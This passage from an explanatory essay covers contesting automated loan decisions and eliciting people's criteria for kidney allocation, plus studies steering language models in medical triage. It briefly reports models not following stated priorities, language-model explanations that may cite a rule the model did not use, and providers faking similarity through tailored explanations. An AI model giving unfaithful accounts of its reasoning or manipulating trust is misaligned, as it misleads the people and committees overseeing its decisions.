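Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could reverse a decision by the bank's own standards: equally good models that disagree, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model ignored.

To look for disagreement, the bank could retrain its model 100 times on the same records, varying choices that it has no strong reason to prefer, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the models are about equally accurate, but 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve. If refusal is correct, 40 models are wrong. If approval is correct, 60 are wrong. In general,

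share of models that are wrong ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

At least 40% of the models are therefore wrong about this applicant, and the bank has no evidence that its own model is right. The bank should draw the models without looking at the applicant's file, because otherwise it could pick ones that agree.

The applicant needs to know the split as well as this minimum. The minimum is 10% whether 90 of the 100 models would approve the loan or only 10 would, but the applicant has a far better case when 90 would. If all 100 agree, the minimum is zero, although they may share a mistake that comes from the records. A split of 60 to 40 shows that the refusal depended partly on chance, which is a good reason to give the file to a person, but it doesn't show that the bank should approve the loan.

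Cases of wrong data are simpler. If correcting the file changes the model's decision, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. Under model A, removing the missed payment is not enough to change the decision. If the bank also took the savings figure from an old statement and the true amount is 5,000, correcting both errors changes it. Huang and Grote note that a counterfactual is an inefficient way to find such errors, because the one the bank sends may concern a different feature. Showing applicants their data and asking them to check it works better.

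The applicant may also have relevant facts that the model doesn't take as input, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues compare this with a student accused of cheating who produces dated drafts of the essay. The refusal can be epistemically correct given the features on file but incorrect once the bank also considers the contract. Since the bank has no model that includes the contract, the applicant has to argue how much it raises the chance of repayment, and they will often have to negotiate with the bank.

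To support this kind of challenge, they offer a proof that ideal models never make more wrong decisions, on average, when given additional facts. As stated, the proof works only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have at least an 80% chance of repaying. If 82 of 100 similar applicants would repay, the bank approves them all and makes 18 mistakes. A new fact then splits them into two groups of 50, one with a 90% chance of repaying and the other with a 74% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 37 of whom would have repaid, and still approves five people who default, so it makes 42 mistakes. The bank still earns more than before, because at this threshold a default costs four times what a good loan brings in.

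An appeal can avoid this result if only refused applicants submit new facts. If the bank judges those facts well, anyone it newly approves has more than an 80% chance of repaying, so appeals should reduce the number of mistakes. Appeals won't correct every wrong refusal, because some applicants would repay for reasons they have no evidence of today, such as a future lottery win.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably entitles people to all of this. On their reading, the right to state a view includes submitting new facts, and the right to an explanation includes learning how uncertain the decision was. The second claim goes beyond what the CJEU decided in CK's case. Training many models would cost lenders money, and each model would have to meet the same fairness standards as the first. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that if a lender cannot support a real challenge, perhaps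 it should not automate the decision.

### Letting applicants query the model

An applicant who could run the model would not have to rely on the bank's choice of explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend such access for a limited set of inputs. Huang and Grote work out a similar proposal in more detail, in which a person who was refused could test a limited number of changes that they choose, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and earlier disputes.

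With two queries, the refused applicant could learn that correcting the missed payment is not enough without the right savings figure, and so know which documents are worth collecting. Someone who suspected discrimination could change their race or sex in a query and see whether the decision changed. The employer could no longer conceal that result by giving only a more convenient counterfactual about experience.

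The number of queries has to be limited because additional queries, like additional counterfactuals, reveal more of the model. Answers can also leak information about the people in the training data. But an applicant who can make only a few queries might miss the one that would reveal a problem. For example, a model might reject a woman of colour and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to try.

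Case workers would know which questions to ask to help people choose, as a doctor does with a headache. They would also be the expensive part, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is reasonable. A case worker would cost more than a €10 phone contract is worth, but the expense is easier to defend for a mortgage or a welfare claim. Huang and Grote also warn that people who learn how a model works can adapt their applications to it, and that already privileged people can do this most easily.

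### Justification instead of explanation

Górski thinks the law should set a different standard, which he calls "justifiable AI". He argues that technical explanations meet the needs of developers, but consumers cannot use the weights and formulas they receive. Companies therefore comply formally while the right to an explanation achieves nothing, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". Under his standard, a lender would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and use them to justify the refusal in an argument that the applicant and a supervisor can follow.

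Górski models explanations of AI decisions on those of judges, who are expected to give written reasons but not to describe their brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report what the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet the same standard. In support, he cites European guidelines under which companies should explain why they consider the data and the profile relevant. He also cites the Berlin data protection authority, which he describes as the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

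This would help the refused applicant, because the bank would have to say why one missed payment should count so heavily, and the applicant could reply that the bank had caused it. Górski's criticism applies less well to counterfactuals, which are technical explanations that most people can understand. His evidence that explanations confuse their readers comes largely from lawyers, who found highlighted passages and similar displays alien to their work, so it does not show that borrowers would do better with a justification.

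More seriously, even a refusal decided by a coin toss can have a sound justification. Górski cites the *Loomis* case in Wisconsin, where the court accepted the use of the secret COMPAS score because the sentence had a separate rationale. If the score influenced the judge, that rationale would not show how.

The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. A judge who finds while writing that the reasons do not support a verdict can change it, but writing a letter after an automated refusal does not change the decision. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against made-up content. This would make it easy to produce convincing letters, including for bad decisions.

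Górski can reply that he wants the right to cover technical explanations as well as justifications, which makes the proposal much stronger. The bank would have to state what its system did, as the CJEU requires, and why that was a proper basis for refusing the loan. An applicant could then challenge either statement, and a supervisor with access to the model could test whether the first was accurate.

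### Standards that a challenge leaves in place

In the scheme of Freiesleben and colleagues, people can challenge the bank's decision only by the bank's own standards. They set aside disputes about the standards themselves, though they accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, for example because past discrimination has shaped the data. They also recognise that their approach suits cases where both sides want the same thing, such as loans for people who will repay.

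The limits of a right to challenge a decision are clearest when the person and the decision-maker want different things. A bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment makes no factual error when it refuses someone with an 85% chance. The health-care score that predicted cost is a harder case, because a low score for a very sick patient could be an accurate prediction of cost. That patient could have corrected their file, queried the model and submitted new facts without finding any error to report.

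Legislators can change the standards from outside, as discrimination law does when it forbids certain criteria even if they predict well. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only what is necessary and proportionate for the loan. If a lender judged an applicant by their social contacts, the applicant could object under this rule even if those contacts predicted repayment. But the rule does not specify how much each permitted fact should count, so an applicant who thinks it absurd for one missed payment to offset 20,000 of income would have to persuade the bank to adopt a different criterion.

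## Building people's criteria into the decision

A loan applicant who thinks a missed payment counts too heavily can usually say so only after being refused, and the bank doesn't have to listen. A more direct way to make decisions follow people's criteria is to ask for the criteria first. A developer questions the people concerned, fits a model to their answers, uses the model to make or guide decisions, and then shows people the results so they can correct the model. Researchers call the questioning stage preference elicitation.

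Many studies that build people's criteria into a model are about who should receive a donated kidney. Nothing that happens after a transplant can show how much a patient's children or years of waiting should have counted, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's decisions with people's own judgements.

### Learning weights from choices

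Few people could say how many years of waiting should offset 20 years of age. Choosing between two patients is easier, so researchers usually ask for dozens of such choices and work out the weights from them. The standard tool, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person will prefer patient A to patient B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (xA − xB)))

Here *xA* and *xB* are the two patients' features, and *w* is the person's list of weights. The dot means multiplying each difference between the patients by its weight and adding the results. A program searches for the weights that make the person's answers most probable.

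Suppose A is 20 years younger than B and each year of age difference is worth 0.045, which gives A an advantage of 0.9. B has waited nine years and A has waited five, and each year of waiting is worth 0.2, which gives B an advantage of 0.8. A leads by 0.1, so the model picks A 52.5% of the time. A hospital system that always gave the kidney to the patient with the higher score would pick A every time.

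Suppose the person's actual rule is to put anyone who has waited more than eight years first. This person picks B every time, but no weight per year of waiting can express the rule. A weight large enough to make B the near-certain choice would also put someone who has waited five years far ahead of someone who has waited one, and this person doesn't care about that difference.

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the US about kidney allocation. Ten of them used thresholds or treated a feature in some other way that a fixed weight can't capture. Some counted a patient's waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had told them was the average survival on dialysis. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants, but not how many.

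### Curves instead of weights

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replace each weight with a curve learned from the person's choices:

P(A over B) = σ( Σᵢ [ hᵢ(xAᵢ) − hᵢ(xBᵢ) ] )

The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the same as before, and *hᵢ* is the curve for feature *i*. If every curve is a straight line, the model is the Bradley-Terry model again. But the curve for waiting time can stay flat for eight years and then jump. A curve can also depend on another feature. For one participant, the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependants.

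The curves predicted 78% of this participant's remaining choices, compared with 76% for a weighted sum. Across the 40 people in the larger of two studies, the averages were 90% and 89%. Curves are only slightly more accurate, so the case for using them depends on what they show about a person's criteria.

It is less certain that the curves show how people reason. Cousins and colleagues programmed a simulated decision-maker to give a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, and the curve showed the jump at six years. For real participants, they had only the choices as evidence. To find out whether a curve describes someone's reasoning, a researcher would at least have to show it to that person and ask.

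### Answers that change

Using weights or curves assumes that people have stable criteria. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by questioning people in up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeating six pairs of patients throughout. In the larger study, which analysed answers from 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on the three contested ones. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

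People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to be the cause. They changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. A person who is nearly indifferent may not mind which patient the system picks, but the choice still matters to both patients.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate weighted model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of possible pairs on average, only slightly more than the 77.7% for models of two different people. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person arises because a session has only 60 questions, too few to determine anyone's weights exactly. Even for simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on only 89.3% of pairs. Real inconsistency therefore probably accounts for about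 7 of the 17 points of disagreement.

### Criteria that a single comparison misses

Some criteria concern the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose someone wants two regions to receive kidneys in proportion to their numbers of patients. Which region should get the next kidney then depends on where the earlier ones went, and a choice between A and B doesn't include that information. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that researchers cannot detect the most extreme criteria of this kind from such choices, even if they suspect that the criteria exist. Ofqual's aim of keeping the national distribution of grades steady was also a criterion about the whole pattern, and a survey about pairs of pupils could easily have missed it.

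Forcing people to choose can also hide conflicts between their criteria. Flanigan and Si give the example of choosing whether a runaway trolley hits your mother or 1,000 strangers. Someone who wants both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family may have no settled answer, so the choice they are forced to make may be arbitrary. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

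One proposal is to ask people directly for their priorities and then interpret their choices in that light. The kidney interviews suggest that both the direct questions and the choices are necessary. Most participants liked the idea of weighting features, but they could say only which ones mattered more, not by how much.

### Food donations, kidney exchanges and public budgets

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue passes donated food to organisations such as food pantries. In the WeBuildAI project, its donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff helped design an algorithm that chooses among hundreds of possible recipients. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), researchers built models of 18 stakeholders' preferences from eight features, including travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation.

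The models act as voters, so each stakeholder has a say in every donation without having to attend to it. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and that the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. This accuracy is good evidence that the models captured the answers, but it doesn't show whether participants were satisfied with where the food went.

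Kidney exchanges swap donors between patients whose own willing donors are incompatible with them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes how researchers surveyed people's moral judgements about patients, turned them into weights and put the weights into a matching algorithm. They tested the algorithm in a simulation but advised against using the weights in a real exchange. Their survey had allowed only two values for features such as age, and they thought patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should have a say first.

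*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for dividing a budget among projects in which participants help set the rule as well as vote. Before the algorithm runs, they decide together how it should balance individual votes against their shared values. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of the budget, so even a voter whose favourite project failed can see which projects their share paid for.

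### Steering language models in medical triage

With a language model, a hospital can describe its criteria in the instructions instead of fitting a model to hundreds of choices. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this approach, using 62 emergency scenarios in which a medic has to choose whom to treat or how to treat them. Each scenario tests one of six attributes on which medics differ.

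| Attribute | What a medic high in it does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | follows the rules even when this seems wasteful | 3 |
| Fairness | treats patients alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | prefers a more certain result, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
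| Moral desert | favours patients who acted well or did not cause their own injury | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | does the most good for the group, even if this means withholding care from some | 21 |

The researchers tell the model to decide like someone high or low in an attribute, and check whether it picks the answer with that label. The score is

alignment accuracy = (1/6) × Σ (matching answers / scenarios for that attribute)

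where the sum runs over the six attributes. A model that ignores its instructions gives the same answer for both targets. It is normally right for one and wrong for the other, so it averages about 50%. Because all attributes count equally, a single protocol scenario is worth 5.6 points of the total, while a single utilitarianism scenario is worth 0.8.

The best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 79.6% for high targets and 76.1% for low ones when the prompt described the attribute. Hu and colleagues then asked it for five answers under the high description and five under the low one. For a high target, they counted each answer under the high description as a vote for the option it chose, and each answer under the low description as a vote against the option it chose. This method raised the scores to 83.0% for high targets and 86.4% for low ones. For Falcon, a smaller model,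 it raised the score for low targets from 38.6% to 48.9% but lowered the score for high ones from 58.3% to 46.5%.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same scenarios. In one, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. Without a target, the model chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. With a target of high moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first and cited that person's moral merit. Four general-purpose models averaged between 65.7% and 75.3% when prompted with such targets. Kaleido is a model that estimates how relevant a value is to an action and whether the value supports the action. Two versions of it averaged 80.7% and 82.6%, but both scored only 50% on fairness.

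The newer prompts do not always work equally well in both directions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, found frequent errors in the original scenarios, so they revised them and expanded the set to 200. When they simply asked GPT-4o to decide, it scored 88.0% for high targets and 22.0% for low ones. These scores add up to 110%, only slightly more than the 100% expected if the model ignored its target. Their method has the model list the relevant attributes, weight them, add up a score for each option and choose the highest. This raised the scores to 90.5% for high targets and 68.0% for low ones.

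A medic can legitimately practise with low risk aversion or a low focus on protocol. If a model resists instructions to decide that way, the medic would get a system that follows someone else's criteria, although a hospital might be glad that the model also resists instructions to be unfair. The table of weights in DecisionFlow is also only as good as the language model that fills it in.

These tests measure whether a model follows a label that the researchers gave to an answer. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with a real clinician, Kohane himself, on which of two patients to see first. Over 200 pairs, agreement with him was 0.17 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for Gemini Advanced, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After Kohane gave the models 100 of his decisions as examples,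 agreement rose to 0.26 for GPT-4o but fell to 0.14 for Gemini Advanced and 0.05 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results varied a lot between runs, so some of these changes may be chance, but none of the models reliably matched his decisions even with the examples.

### Priorities that nobody chose

A model that receives no criteria still has to weigh one kind of mistake against another. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, measured how current models do this when deciding whether to send patients to an emergency department. If missing an emergency is *k* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a patient with probability *p* of needing emergency care should go when

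p > 1 / (1 + k)

This is the same kind of threshold as the bank's. When *k* is 10, anyone with more than a 9.1% chance should go. When *k* is 0.1, the chance must be above 90.9%.

To find a model's own *k*, the researchers prompted it for the probability in one query and a decision in another, then calculated which ratio best explained its decisions across many cases. They didn't need access to the model's internals or its stated reasons. The method assumes that the model's decisions roughly follow the probabilities it gives. If its stated probability is 30% but its decisions fit a probability of 10%, the recovered ratio will be wrong.

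The defaults varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10% of other patients. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught between 94% and 100% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of other patients. All the models Yamin and colleagues tested were good at ranking patients by risk, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly underlies ChatGPT Health. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from priorities rather than medical knowledge.

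When researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, without more unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold for referral would normally send more healthy people to hospital too, so the instruction may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own estimates. The main test included only 64 emergencies, many of them variations on the same cases, and the researchers could not rerun the original service.

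Models also differed in how closely they followed a stated ratio. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's models followed it closely, though DeepSeek's did so only when they reasoned before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shifted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's models hardly shifted when reasoning was off or minimal. A hospital that writes its priorities into a prompt therefore has to test whether the model follows them.

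### AI that reasons like its user

Keswani and colleagues argued in 2026 for cognitive alignment, in which an AI system reasons like its user, as well as reaching similar decisions, and reports that reasoning faithfully. They imagine a doctor whose hospital requires that an AI system allocate kidneys on the doctor's behalf. One system decides as the doctor would when calm and rested, and another makes similar decisions by a method that the doctor understands but finds foreign. The researchers expect many people to prefer the first system.

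To test this, they surveyed 150 people in the US and analysed 142 of the responses. Participants read about three kinds of AI. The first could not explain how it reached its decisions. The second explained its process accurately, but reasoned in a way that could feel foreign. The third also explained its process accurately, and mirrored "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem". When asked, 86.6% said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the third kind if all three were equally accurate.

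That standard is easy to meet, since one imagined scenario was enough. The wording also makes the third kind sound best. Many people gave examples about wanting to understand a decision, but an AI with unfamiliar reasoning could also help them understand its decisions if it explained them well. A thoughtful, informed person may also reason quite differently from the participant.

The questions about particular uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority preferred humanlike reasoning in 5 of 16 domains. Those five included advice on moral dilemmas, the allocation of scarce medical care, bail and military targeting. Loans and job applications were also among the 16, but no such majority was reported for them. For fraud alerts, investment risk and software faults, people tended to prefer the AI with unfamiliar reasoning.

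When participants were asked about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, over a quarter said it was essential that the AI decide as they would if they had enough time and information, and another quarter called this very desirable. A majority considered accuracy essential. All participants came from an online panel, three quarters were White, and only a tenth were 30 or younger, so the percentages may not hold for the US as a whole, let alone elsewhere.

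### Whether people delegate more

People's survey answers may differ from what they do when they can delegate a decision. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Summerville and colleagues (2025) in which both online participants and military triage experts were more willing to delegate to an AI that they thought made medical decisions as they would. McVay and colleagues (2025) likewise found that participants trusted an AI more and delegated to it more when it ranked ethical considerations as they did.

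People can accept a decision-maker whose criteria differ somewhat from their own. In a study by Borders and colleagues (2025), medics were willing to leave decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, as long as the difference stayed within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in triage were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who favoured their own group. A developer may therefore need to treat some criteria as adjustable and others as fixed limits.

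This evidence is about perceived similarity, which a provider can fake by adjusting its explanations to the user, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiment. Willingness to delegate is a good sign only if the system actually shares the person's criteria.

### Performance, bias and changes of mind

Keswani and colleagues count accuracy among the most important criteria and don't call for cognitive alignment in every system. For fraud alerts, good test performance seems to be enough, whatever criteria the system uses, because a bank can find out which alerts were correct. For kidneys, a hospital can measure survival but has no independent record of who deserved priority, so it can't judge performance without first settling the criteria. Imitating people's reasoning also doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The curves in the kidney study predicted people's choices at least as well as a random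 forest or a neural network did.

A more serious worry is that an AI that faithfully copies human reasoning would also copy its prejudices. Over half of the survey participants wanted the AI to correct systematic errors or biases, and many also wanted it to decide as they would. It can do both only if someone can identify which parts of a person's reasoning are errors. Readable curves make this easier. For example, a doctor who sees a drop in priority for obese patients can decide whether it reflects surgical risk or dislike, and remove it if it reflects dislike.

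People's choices can also contradict what they say. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who claims to value a variety of educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. Machine learning researchers have usually trusted the choices over the stated values. Keswani and colleagues would show the manager the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision, though they admit there is little evidence on how best to do this. Asking seems better than automatically following either the choices or the stated values, because the choices may reflect a bias the manager would reject or a reason the manager forgot to mention. But rejected candidates may not want the manager to judge whether the choices were biased.

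Criteria also change while researchers are collecting them. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while discussing it. In interviews for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), someone who had developed a system for allocating resources said that many stakeholders ended the process with very different priorities from those they began with, and compared the work to "trying to hit a moving target". Some of these changes are improvements, because people thought of reasons they had missed. A hospital could let people discuss their criteria before it fits a model, repeat the questions every year or so, and send close cases to a committee.

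### Whose criteria count

Even stable and carefully considered criteria differ between people. Suppose 60 of 100 people surveyed would give a kidney to the younger patient, and 40 to the one who has waited longer. A single Bradley-Terry model of all their answers gives the younger patient a 60% chance of being preferred. If the hospital always follows the higher score, the younger patient gets the kidney every time, and the views of the 40 have no effect. Fitting a separate model to each person and following the majority preference has the same result. The hospital could instead allocate 40% of kidneys by waiting time, but the survey cannot show which arrangement is fairer.

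*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises the earlier kidney-exchange study for pooling everyone's answers into one set of scores although respondents varied greatly. Language models may narrow the range of views further. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the same 14 kidney choices to people and to several models. People went against the human majority in 17.3% of their answers, while eight models went against their own usual choices in between 0.2% and 6.2% of theirs. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin. Training them on a small number of human decisions brought their answers closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, but did not fully reproduce human uncertainty.

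Someone also has to decide who answers the questions. Patients, donors, surgeons and taxpayers all have a claim to be asked how kidneys should be allocated, and their criteria may conflict. The conflict is sharper for loans, because the bank loses money when a borrower defaults, while applicants are the ones harmed by a mistaken refusal. How much say each group should have can't be settled by an elicitation method.

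*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses San Francisco's school assignment system to argue that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. Parents can rank the schools on offer, but they can't use the ranking to say that they want different schools or a different system. The paper recommends public discussion of the goals and more ways to express priorities. People who take part in such discussions also need some power over the decision. Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about Smart Check but continued the experiment after they asked the city to stop.

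### Checking which criteria the system uses

Once people have stated their criteria, they can check an explanation of a decision against them. Without stated criteria, a refused loan applicant who reads that a missed payment lowered their score by 10 points can't tell whether the bank meant it to count that much. But if a hospital committee has agreed to give priority to patients who have waited at least eight years, and an explanation gives age as the main reason for refusing someone who has waited nine, either the explanation is wrong or the system isn't following the rule.

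If the model is readable, the committee can check whether its waiting-time curve jumps at eight years. A language model's explanation of its own decision is weaker evidence, because it may cite the committee's rule even if the model didn't use it, so the committee should also test the decisions. It could take 200 past pairs of patients, change one patient's waiting time in each from 7.9 to 8.1 years, and count how often the kidney goes to the other patient when the rule requires it.

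Such a test can uncover a mistake in the elicitation as well as in the system. Suppose the system follows the rule exactly, and the committee sees it give a kidney to someone who has waited 8.1 years rather than to a far sicker patient who has waited 7.9. The members may realise they never meant the rule to be so strict. They can then revise the rule, but this helps the sicker patient only if they run the test before the system allocates real kidneys.
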